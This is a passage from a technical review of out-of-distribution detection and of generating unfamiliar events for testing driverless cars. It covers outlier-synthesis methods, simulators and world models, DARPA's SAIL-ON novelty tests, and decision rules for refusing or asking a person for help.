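The table compares these methods on two standard sets of known classes, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, using figures from Liao and colleagues and from Gao and colleagues. The unfamiliar pictures are mostly scenes and textures, plus house numbers for CIFAR-100 and nature photographs for ImageNet-100.

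| Method | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 80.2% | 0.771 | 48.7% | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours, no outliers | 74.3% | 0.795 | 41.4% | 0.912 |
| Lee's GAN | 87.4% | 0.692 | 85.4% | 0.670 |
| VOS | 74.0% | 0.795 | 49.0% | 0.900 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 0.902 | 38.8% | 0.920 |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 0.974 | 35.4% | 0.924 |
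| GOOD | 19.5% | 0.947 | 17.7% | 0.963 |

The diffusion methods clearly outperform the GAN, and on CIFAR-100 they do far better than using no outliers. BOOD's advantage over Dream-OOD almost disappears on ImageNet-100. BOOD's AUROC there is only about 0.01 above that of the nearest-neighbour method, which needs no generated images.

GOOD's lead on ImageNet-100 comes largely from a new way of scoring test images. With the plain energy score, the one that Dream-OOD and BOOD used, its FPR95 was 30.8% and its AUROC 0.928. That is still better than BOOD, but an earlier method called NCIS had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.933 in the same comparison. The new score combines energy with nearest-neighbour distance, and the weight on distance is

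$$w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}} \,\|\, q_{\text{known}})}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant, $q_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of distances in the test set and $q_{\text{known}}$ is the distribution for familiar images. The detector therefore uses information about the whole test set before it judges any single image. A car that meets one strange event has no such collection to consult.

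Gao and colleagues left BOOD out of their CIFAR-100 comparison, although BOOD's published averages are better than GOOD's. The baselines also differed. Without outliers, FPR95 was 48.3% in the GOOD experiments and roughly 80% in the earlier papers, so the CIFAR-100 results don't show which method is better.

### Geometrically constrained outliers

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, return to feature space and replace the random draws of VOS with chosen directions. Their method, GCOS, uses principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 90% of a class's variation, and builds outliers only along the remaining, narrow ones. An outlier has the form

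$$z_{\text{out}} = \mu \pm \alpha v$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of the class, $v$ is a narrow direction and $\alpha$ is the distance to move.

To choose $\alpha$, the program sets aside some familiar images and measures their Mahalanobis distances from their class. It finds the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances, then searches along $v$ for the two points at exactly those distances. The outlier is a random point between the two. The program repeats the measurements at the start of each pass through the training data, because the features change during training.

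Suppose a class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. GCOS would place its outliers between 2.45 and 3.03 units above or below the centre. VOS would draw from an elongated ring around the whole class, so some of its outliers would lie 30 or more units left or right of the centre, along the direction in which familiar examples already vary.

Karzanov and Detyniecki consider the usual tests too easy, because an animal classifier rarely has to reject a photograph of a texture. Their four tests take unfamiliar images from the same field as the known ones. The first uses handwritten digits in different colours from the fixed colour each digit had in training. The second uses five dog breeds that were not among the ten in the training set. The third uses damaged industrial objects after training on only undamaged ones. The fourth uses eye diseases other than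 diabetic retinopathy, which the classifier grades. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Damaged objects | Eye diseases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| VOS | 0.947 | 0.993 | 0.804 | 0.705 | 0.862 |
| Dream-OOD | 0.960 | 0.790 | 0.947 | 0.734 | 0.858 |
| NCIS | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 0.753 | 0.920 |
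| GCOS, main result | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 0.929 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.766 | 0.914 |

GCOS beats NCIS in the main result, but its mean over five runs with different random starting points is slightly worse than NCIS's single figure. FPR95 varied more. For the dog breeds, it was 0% in the main result but averaged 24% over the five runs. GCOS looks better than VOS and Dream-OOD on these tests, and it needs little computation because it generates no images, but whether it beats NCIS is unclear.

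Only the dog breeds are clearly inputs with no label. A 3 in the wrong colour is still a 3, and a cracked bottle is still a bottle. An eye with glaucoma may be correctly labelled "no diabetic retinopathy", although a doctor would want a warning.

Karzanov and Detyniecki describe their method, GCOS, as competitive but not dominant on the more commonly tested unfamiliar images, which are less similar to the training data. For ImageNet-100, they started with a network already trained on all thousand ImageNet categories. GCOS then had an FPR95 of 27.6% and VOS had 28.4%, down from 49.0% for VOS in the earlier comparison. Much of VOS's improvement probably comes from the broader initial training, and it far exceeds the 0.8-point difference between the two methods.

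### Where these methods place the unknown

VOS, BOOD and GCOS search in different directions, but all three rely on the assumption that a boundary close to the known classes will also exclude whatever lies farther away. The far class in the Gaussian example shows that the outliers alone do not guarantee this. VOS and GCOS are also limited to the features that the classifier computes. Training on generated pictures can add features that the last layer did not previously receive, because the pictures pass through the whole network.

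Methods that generate pictures are also limited by the image generator. Gao and colleagues warn that GOOD relies on what a pretrained diffusion model has learned, which may limit the diversity of its outliers. They think this is why picture-based methods have trouble with the Textures collection, whose images have features that Stable Diffusion struggles to reproduce. Liao and colleagues expect BOOD to have the same problem when the known data differ greatly from the generator's training data.

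A smaller experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how much the generator can contribute. They trained a classifier on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used it to steer a diffusion model away from those five. The generated images moved towards the other five. But the diffusion model had itself been trained on CIFAR-10, presumably on all ten classes, so it had already learned the classes that were new to the classifier.

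Stable Diffusion was probably trained on pictures of tsunamis, so it may be able to generate one. But Dream-OOD, BOOD and GOOD all start from a known class and move a limited distance away from it. Starting from "car", they would mostly produce strange cars, and from "clear road", strange roads. Some of those roads might be under water, but the procedure doesn't target floods. An engineer could request a flood in a text prompt, but would have to think of it first.

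## Can language models and simulators produce events a system has never met?

A language model might suggest a flood that the engineer has not thought of, because its training text covers far more categories than any classifier's label set. Simulators and video models also contain knowledge that a classifier's training data lack, such as how vehicles move or what a tornado looks like. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder et al., 2024) distinguishes methods that search existing data from "knowledge-driven" ones, in which experts try to anticipate cases that the data do not contain. Much recent work tries to automate the knowledge-driven kind. The methods differ in how the event is chosen: by a person, from a list, by a search program or by a model.

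### Asking a language model what is missing

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, used language models to write examples of categories that a text classifier had never seen. Their method, CoNAL, has two steps:

1. Give GPT-3 a short instruction and the names of the known classes, and let it continue the list. The team did this five times, combined the results and removed synonyms of the known classes with a thesaurus.
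2. Pick one of the new names at random, show a smaller model (GPT-J) one real example from each known class, and ask it for an example of the new class in the same style. The team repeated this until it had 100,000 examples.

In one test, a classifier learned to sort tweets by emotion without any examples of "sadness". GPT-3 then suggested names for new classes, including "curiosity", "despair" and "disappointment". The team deleted "sadness" whenever GPT-3 produced it, in case GPT-3 had seen the dataset in its own training. This makes the test stricter, though "despair" is close enough to "sadness" to give a strong hint about the missing class.

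The classifier then trains on real and generated text together, with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p(\cdot \mid x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; c(x_{\text{new}}) - c(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary error $\ell$ on a real example $x$ with label $y$. In the second term, $c$ is the largest softmax probability, $x_{\text{new}}$ is a generated example and $\lambda$ is 1. If the classifier's confidence is 0.9 on a generated tweet and 0.7 on a real one, the penalty is 0.2. If its confidence on the generated tweet is 0.6 instead, there is no penalty. Outlier exposure is stricter because it pushes the probabilities for every generated example towards an even split across the classes.

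The milder penalty is useful because many generated examples belong to known classes. The team checked 400 generated news items by hand and found that 41% belonged to a new class and about half to a known one. On a small dataset of questions, outlier exposure with generated examples lowered the classifier's accuracy on known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%. With CoNAL's objective, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on every dataset.

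The table gives the average AUROC over four datasets. All rows except the first use CoNAL's objective.

| Extra training examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.711 |
| Generated in the style of the data, without new class names | 0.779 |
| CoNAL | 0.794 |
| Generated from the true name of the missing class | 0.806 |
| Real examples of the missing class | 0.880 |

Knowing the true names of the missing classes added only 0.012 to CoNAL's result, while real examples added another 0.074. The main difficulty was therefore writing realistic examples. But the names were fairly easy to guess, because the missing classes were ordinary and fitted the rest of the list. Xu and colleagues warn that the classifier may still fail on outliers that a language model is unlikely to generate.

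### What stronger models added

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, skip the second step. They ask a language model for categories that look like the known ones and add these names to the phrases that CLIP compares with an image. The familiarity score is

$$S(x) = \max_{i \in \text{known}} p_i - 0.25 \max_{k \in \text{added}} p_k$$

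In the earlier CLIP example, once "tsunami" is on the list, "car" gets 0.007 and "tsunami" 0.99, so $S$ is about −0.24 and the detector flags the photograph of the wave. This works only if the language model suggests "tsunami" or the name of something that looks like one.

Cao and colleagues tested the method with birds, cars, food and pets as the known classes. The unfamiliar images showed quite different things, such as places and textures. The added names reduced the average FPR95 from 2.7% for an earlier CLIP-based method to 0.2%, close to the result with the true names of the unfamiliar classes. But the test was easy, since CLIP's largest similarity score alone missed only 0.7%. The method also uses separate prompts for distant categories, similar categories and other species of the same kind, so a person has to decide how different the unfamiliar images will be before the language model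 chooses the names.

Some later methods also use images to choose the outliers. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) prompts a multimodal model with a typical picture of each known class to get outlier names. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a multimodal model to write a prompt from a picture of a known class, and a diffusion model to repaint the picture from that prompt. It then adjusts the result using a detector's score, much as GOOD does.

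A dictionary can replace the language model. *NegRefine* (2025) describes a method that takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and keeps those least similar to the known labels. This outlier list can include subtypes of known classes. If "daisy" is a known label and "blue-eyed African daisy" is on the list, CLIP may match a photo of a daisy more closely to the more specific name, and the detector will reject a familiar flower.

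Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) report the most impressive results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They used Llama 3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to write unfamiliar text and trained a classifier to recognise it. The table compares this classifier's FPR95 with that of a classifier trained on real examples of the unfamiliar text.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Energy score | Generated examples | Real examples |
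|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Python problems | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 70.4% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Statements about minority groups | 84.9% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Conversations about unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Conversations about unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 92.9% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

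The prompts explain much of this success. For the maths test, the team asked Llama for maths problems about a named person or subject, with numbers in them. For the Python test, it asked for programming problems that beginners could solve, which is also how the test's creators describe theirs. People therefore chose the event, knowing what the test would contain. The zeros show that Llama can imitate a kind of text when asked for it, but not that it can anticipate one. In one exception, a classifier trained on generated maths problems and generated statements about minority groups also caught every Python problem, although it had trained on none.

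### Searching a simulator for a crash

A driving system has to be tested on how an event unfolds as well as on what kind of event it is. In a simulator, a search program can look for the version of a scene that makes the system fail. The program needs a set of numbers that describe the scene, a measure of danger, and an optimiser that changes the numbers to increase the danger.

In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched for dangerous encounters between a car and a cyclist at a junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Four numbers describe the cyclist: two for the starting position, one for the direction, and one for how close the car must come before the cyclist sets off. A neural network receives the car's route and target speed and produces a Gaussian distribution for each number. The program draws the position first, and the direction depends on it,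 because a cyclist on the left must head right to meet the car.

The measure of danger is a reward:

$$R = -d + r_{\text{crash}} - r_{\text{near}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the car and the cyclist, $r_{\text{crash}}$ is 10 if they collide and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{near}}$ is 20 if the cyclist starts within 3 metres of the car's route. A miss by 8 metres gives a reward of −8. A collision in which the two centres are 2 metres apart gives 8, or −12 if the cyclist started on the route. Without the $r_{\text{near}}$ penalty, the program could simply place cyclists in front of the car.

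The optimiser runs 16 scenes, shifts the distributions towards the values that produced high rewards, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. The network was trained on ten routes and tested on four others. It placed the cyclist on the left of the junction for left turns and on the right for right turns, where human drivers tend to overlook people. Random sampling caused few collisions, and scenes designed by people worked only for certain routes and speeds. Trying every combination would take about 10,800 runs for each route and speed, even at the coarse spacing Ding and colleagues chose.

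The car in these experiments used a simple controller that followed a set path. Its collisions are evidence that the search works, but they are a poor guide to how a car that watches for cyclists would perform. The search also found only one region of dangerous scenes at a time, although a cyclist could approach from either side.

People chose the kind of event, a cyclist crossing at a junction, and the search chose where and when it happened. No setting of the four numbers could produce a different kind of event, such as a wave. Ding and colleagues repeated the search for a vehicle running a red light and for two kinds of turn, which they picked because American crash statistics list them as especially costly.

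*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a genetic algorithm that searches for combinations of prompt words for Stable Diffusion by repeatedly recombining its best candidates. The algorithm balances the severity of the hazard against how much of the range of cases the tests cover. It can find a combination that no person had considered, but it can only combine factors that people have encoded.

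### Adding language models and diffusion

Newer systems let an engineer describe a crash in a sentence. In *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025), a language model turns the description into a script for the driving simulator CARLA. An attempt succeeds if the script runs and produces the kind of collision described.

*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a diffusion model to make the vehicles move more naturally. In the first of its two stages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is instructed, for example, to make a vehicle cut in and cause a rear-end collision, and it controls both that vehicle and the one it is meant to hit. It plans ten video frames, or 0.4 seconds, at a time. A second language-model component checks each plan and sends back any that breaks a rule or does not bring the crash closer.

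In the second stage, Gemini picks a few key moments from the result, such as the start of the lane change and the collision. A diffusion model trained on motorway traffic then generates new paths for all the vehicles. At each denoising step, the program steers the paths towards these anchor points, and away from the road edge and from unwanted collisions. The anchor part of the steering is

$$J_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_i \big\|p(t_i) - p_i\big\|^2$$

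where $p_i$ is the position chosen for time $t_i$ and $p(t_i)$ is the vehicle's position on the current path. Between the anchors, the diffusion model is free to fill in ordinary driving.

Jiang and colleagues compared the system with their own versions of two earlier systems, LLMscenario and LD-Scene. In LLMscenario, a language model rewrites the vehicles' paths directly, while in LD-Scene it writes the formula that steers a diffusion model.

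| Measure | LLMscenario | LD-Scene | AnchorDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended vehicles collide | 83% | 69% | 86% |
| Scene matches the instruction | 78% | 55% | 81% |
| One of the two vehicles leaves the road | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Difference from real speeds and accelerations (lower is better) | 7.64 | 0.72 | 1.15 |

The 86% measures how reliably the system produces a crash that a person has requested. It is not the failure rate of a driving system, because the program generated the movements of both vehicles, and in the cut-in example Gemini was supposed to keep the victim at its original speed.

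*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by separating the attack from the response. A language model turns a description into a formal specification, in which every condition has a numerical score that is positive when the scene meets it. For example, to score the condition "at some point the gap is below 8 metres", the program takes the highest value of 8 minus the gap. If the gap is 20, 12 and then 6 metres, the values are −12, −4 and 2, so the score is 2 and the scene passes. For a condition that must always hold, the program takes the lowest value instead.

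Zeng and colleagues' program computes an attacking vehicle's path and the tested car's response in separate steps. If it optimised both together, the tested car's safety conditions could push the attacker away and cancel the attack, or the attacker could chase the car as it tried to escape. The program first changes the attacker's path while the tested car keeps its original one. It then fixes the attacker's path and computes a response that may begin only once the attack is observable. A scene that passes therefore contains both a threat and a way to avoid it. Engineers can then replace the computed response with a real planner and see whether the planner does as well.

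The method's rate of valid scenes was 14 percentage points higher than that of a conventional objective tuned separately for each type of scene. The US road-safety regulator has a list of kinds of pre-crash situation. The public data could represent 16 of these, and the method produced at least one valid scene for 11 of them. Machine-learning planners failed more often on the generated scenes than on the originals. The language model drafts the details of a crash that is already on the regulator's list, and the program fits it to a particular road.

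### The Waymo World Model

For all these simulators, somebody has to define the objects and how they can move. A world model instead learns from video to generate an environment that responds to actions. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, Genie 3, for driving.

Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce the output of its cars' sensors, including cameras and lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and represents the surroundings as a three-dimensional cloud of points. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the further training has to teach the model what lidar would record in the kinds of scenes it learned from video. Waymo says the resulting model can generate situations that its cars have never observed, whereas most simulation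 models in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data.

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- They can specify the car's driving actions and see how the scene would have developed if it had, for instance, gone ahead instead of yielding.
- They can change the layout of the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- They can describe a change of weather or time of day in words, or request a completely new scene.

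The published scenes include a tornado, a raging fire, a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and snow on a tropical street. Others show an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and a tumbleweed the size of a car. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

An engineer could presumably give the model the Reddit video of the tsunami from the start of this reference. The scene would follow real footage until the point where the driver turns. But if the simulated car turned earlier or took another street, the model would have to generate whatever the dashcam did not record, including how fast the water spread there.

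The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match reality, for rare or ordinary events. For an event that no Waymo car has recorded, there may be no real lidar data to compare with. This could matter in a flood, where still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car and leave a gap in the point cloud, while floating debris returns the pulse normally. A video from the web shows how the water looks but not which pulses come back. Waymo could partly test this by withholding some rare events that its cars did record, generating them from a description, and comparing the generated lidar data with the recorded data.

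*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes planning software for an underwater vehicle. Its developers built the software in a simulator where sensor readings changed only when the surroundings did. At sea, readings also vary because of noise. The software would have kept finding discrepancies and making new plans, so the developers had to add a step that simplified the readings.

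The announcement also does not report how Waymo's driving software performed in the published scenes, or how engineers decide which events to simulate. In the examples, a person seems to have chosen the event through a prompt, a layout or a piece of footage, and the model supplied the details. Somebody still has to request an event, although Genie 3's broad training greatly increases the number of events an engineer can request.

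### Keeping the new events secret

In most of these experiments, the same team built the detector or the driving system and chose what would be new to it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, separated the two jobs in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty). Some teams built novelty generators, and others built agents that had to detect the novelties and adapt to them.

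SAIL-ON defined a novelty as a situation that violates an agent's explicit or implicit assumptions about the world, including other agents and how everything interacts. A working group divided novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Doctor and colleagues say the last level covers series of changes that no agent directly causes, so a tsunami would belong there. Other researchers have used the levels as a checklist for their own tests. *NovPhy* (2023), for example, used them to design new situations for agents that reason about physical objects.

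Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe one of the generators, a version of Monopoly called GNOME that they demonstrated in 2020. It makes three main kinds of change:

- An attribute novelty alters a property of something familiar. If Boardwalk becomes the only lime-green property, its owner has a complete colour group and can build on it immediately.
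- A class novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as a new type of building or a biased die. Even an extra ordinary die matters. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. With three dice, this is impossible.
- A representation novelty changes how the game is laid out, for example by scrambling the squares or stretching a tax square over five spaces.

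An agent plays a series of games against three opponents that cannot adapt. The first games are ordinary, and every later game contains the novelty. The agent's developers do not know in advance how many ordinary games there will be. The agent has to signal when it has detected the change, and it is not allowed to stop and retrain. The evaluators compare its share of wins before and after the novelty appears.

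The evaluators used a library of about 45 to 50 novelties and kept the generator secret. They sometimes released a few used examples to help the teams prepare for the next round. Kejriwal and Thomas admit that the tests also depend on good faith, since an agent could look for traces of a change in the software rather than in the game. People wrote the library, and the program sometimes chose details at random, such as whether a game would have three, four or five dice. The changes were new to the agents and their developers, but the evaluation team had thought of every kind of change and built a simulator that could represent it.

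*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of one agent. In a game with four equally good players, each would win 25% of the time.

| Novelty | Detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% |
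| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% |

The agent missed about two thirds of the hard representation novelties and still won more often than in the ordinary game. The medium attribute novelties made the game easier for it, perhaps because they hurt its opponents more. Only the hard class novelties brought its win rate close to 25%, and the best competing agent won 43% of its games on those. How new a change looks to its designer is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

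## What is the right response to such an input, and who supplies it?

A program can generate a picture of a flooded street without generating the right response to it. A classifier learns from pairs of an input and a target, the output it is trained to produce. The target for a photograph of a car is "car", but when a picture fits no label, somebody has to decide what the classifier, or the vehicle, should do.

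### Four possible targets

Outlier exposure uses an even spread over the known labels as its target. With $K$ labels, the training penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{even}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

This penalty is smallest when every label has a probability of $1/K$. For the four-label classifier's probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, the penalty is 1.95, and the minimum is 1.39. The label set does not change, but the output becomes ambiguous because a photograph too dark to make out should also get equal probabilities, even though it may show an ordinary car.

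An extra "none of these" class, trained with the penalty $-\log p_{\text{none}}$, can separate a dark photograph from a strange object. But as with any "other" label, the classifier learns only what the chosen examples happen to share.

When the target response is refusal, the classifier gives no answer and passes the input to a person or other software. The designer has to set a penalty for refusing, because a classifier that could refuse without one would never answer.

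The target can also be an action, such as a path for turning the car round. The other three targets only signal that the usual labels don't apply, so the car's response depends on the software that receives the signal. In the Uber crash, the label "other" led that software to treat a walking woman as stationary. An action target avoids this problem only if somebody knows the right action.

### Chow's rule

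The standard rule for refusing comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a refusal costs $c$. If the classifier answers with label $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_k$, so that is also the expected cost. The cheapest answer is the label with the highest probability, $p_{\max}$. Answering is at least as good as refusing when

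$$1 - p_{\max} \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p_{\max} \ge 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.1$, an error is as bad as ten refusals, so the classifier should answer only when its top probability is at least 0.9. It should refuse the photograph with a top probability of 0.64, because answering has an expected loss of 0.36 and refusing has a loss of 0.1.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 photographs, 800 with a top probability of 0.98 and 200 with 0.60, and that each error adds 1 to the total loss and each refusal adds 0.1. Answering all of them gives an expected loss of 96, with 16 from the first group and 80 from the second. Refusing all of them gives a loss of 100. Chow's rule answers the 800 and refuses the 200, which gives an expected loss of 36.

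The probabilities only have to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $c = 0.2$ it makes no difference whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

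Separate thresholds do not help much with an input that has no label. Suppose that, given everything visible in a photograph, the chance of a car is 0.09, of any other listed object 0.01, and of something unlisted 0.90. A classifier that considers only listed objects divides 0.09 by 0.10 and gets 0.90 for "car". Under Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$, it answers "car" and has a 91% chance of being wrong, even though its estimates of the listed objects' relative chances are correct.

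Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when some inputs are unfamiliar. The classifier should refuse when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})(1 - p_{\max}) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

$c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for refusing a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one, and the remaining weight is the penalty for mislabelling a familiar one. $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ measure how likely the input is among familiar inputs and among unfamiliar ones, respectively. Chow's rule is the special case in which $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero.

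With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$, $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$ and a top probability of 0.97, the left side is 0.055 if the input is ten times as likely among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones, so the classifier should answer. If the input is equally likely among both, the left side is 0.415 and the classifier should refuse, whatever its top probability.

Familiar data alone is not enough to estimate the ratio in this formula, so Narasimhan and colleagues either replace it with the score of an existing OOD detector or estimate it from an additional sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

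### When refusing is the expensive choice

Chow's rule also assumes that every refusal has the same cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost $c(x)$ varies with the input, so the threshold becomes $1 - c(x)$. For a driverless car, refusing usually means stopping, which might do very little harm in a quiet street but is fatal in front of a tsunami. If refusing costs as much as the worst error, $c(x)$ is 1 and the threshold is 0, so the classifier should always answer, even though all of its answers are wrong. The car would also have to recognise the event to know that $c(x)$ was high.

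It makes more sense to compare actions directly. Suppose a car sees water ahead and has two options, with the made-up costs below.

| Action | Cost if the water is still | Cost if a wave is coming | Expected cost, 0.1% chance of a wave | Expected cost, 1% chance of a wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Retreat | 5 | 100 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

Retreating becomes the better choice once the chance of a wave exceeds about 0.44%. At 1%, the car should turn round even though there is a 99% chance that the water is still. A rule that acts on the most probable label would not turn it round. However, an engineer has to include the wave among the possibilities and assign a loss to each action, which again requires having thought of the wave.

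Templeton explains in *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?* that developers prefer to stop a car when it doesn't understand a situation, because acting is usually much riskier than doing nothing. He says in a comment that "stop and ask" suits most floods. More caution would have helped at a recent fire. Barmann (2026), in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*, reports that Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, recalled all its vehicles after one apparently drove into a smoke-filled emergency scene on 20 June.

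Templeton suggests that the car could retreat from the tsunami without identifying the water. Its three-dimensional sensors would show something huge approaching, and a map of the road would show that the object did not belong there. Software for avoiding a car in the wrong lane might then make the car back away. A driverless car can also make a very quick three-point turn, or reverse more confidently than a person if its sensors work as well behind as in front.

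One reader objected that if all the sensors showed a wall of water, a sensible engineer would assume the sensors had failed. The reader added that the car might instead have driven off a bridge, in which case it should open its doors. Both interpretations are reasonable, but they call for different actions. A retreat rule based on "something huge is coming" would have to distinguish them within seconds.

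Templeton puts more weight on keeping the car away from the wave. Earthquake detectors give warning of a tsunami, and terrain maps show which roads are low, so a car that received the warning could head for high ground before the wave arrives. Waymo has used official warnings in this way, pausing its San Francisco service after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. With a warning, the car doesn't have to work out the right response from its camera images, because the people who run the warning system have already done so, though only for dangers they monitor.

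### The case for asking for help

Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that AI systems should learn to recognise unfamiliar situations, ask a person what to do, and act cautiously until help arrives. His main reason is that training data can leave the right answer undetermined. For example, if a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase there, its training data don't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A better learning algorithm can't settle this, so the robot needs outside information. Plaut favours requests over constant supervision, which would need too many people, who might also respond too slowly.

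The experiments show that it is hard to know when to ask for help. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They let the agent hand control to a "mentor" that pursued the real goal. Two sophisticated OOD detectors were no better than chance at picking when to do this. Asking when the agent's top probability was low worked better, as did a crude rule of asking with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut notes that the crude rule works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, so a late request is still useful.

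Plaut and his colleagues also prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes the agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from those it knows.

Another theorem covers agents with no mentor. Such an agent may follow its learned policy or abstain, and abstaining always earns a reward of 0. Because it always has this safe alternative, the agent can explore gradually outwards from familiar situations. A tsunami breaks this assumption, since a car that abstains by stopping gets a catastrophic result. The theorem would apply only if the car had another fallback that was safe in every situation it might meet.

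Software that works on a computer can often stop with little loss. In a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, the team told each model to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that the instructions may have worked partly by reminding the models about safety, which could have helped even without the option to quit.

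A car in traffic can't always wait for help, and many cars may need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the Saturday of the power cut, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

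A small overload is enough to cause this. If assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive, 300 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. In a tsunami, every car near the shore would probably send a request, and none of them could wait that long.

Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a wider failure of wireless communications would have left the cars unable to get any help. He also speculates that the cars may have rejected the assistants' recommendations, or that the order in which Waymo's system handled requests may have made the delays worse. Photographs from that day show some robotaxis blocking others.

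Engineers call the safe state that a car enters when it can't continue a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for this state, so that pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not no longer qualifies. US regulators are also applying pressure. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes a crackdown on driverless cars that physically impede emergency services.

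Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In effect, people worked out the right response after the event and added it for next time.

### Testing without an answer key

Software testers face the same shortage of answers when they generate thousands of inputs, and call it the oracle problem. One solution is to run several programs on the same input and look for disagreement. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied this to neural networks. Their program starts with an image $x$ that all the networks give the same label $c$, then changes it to increase

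$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

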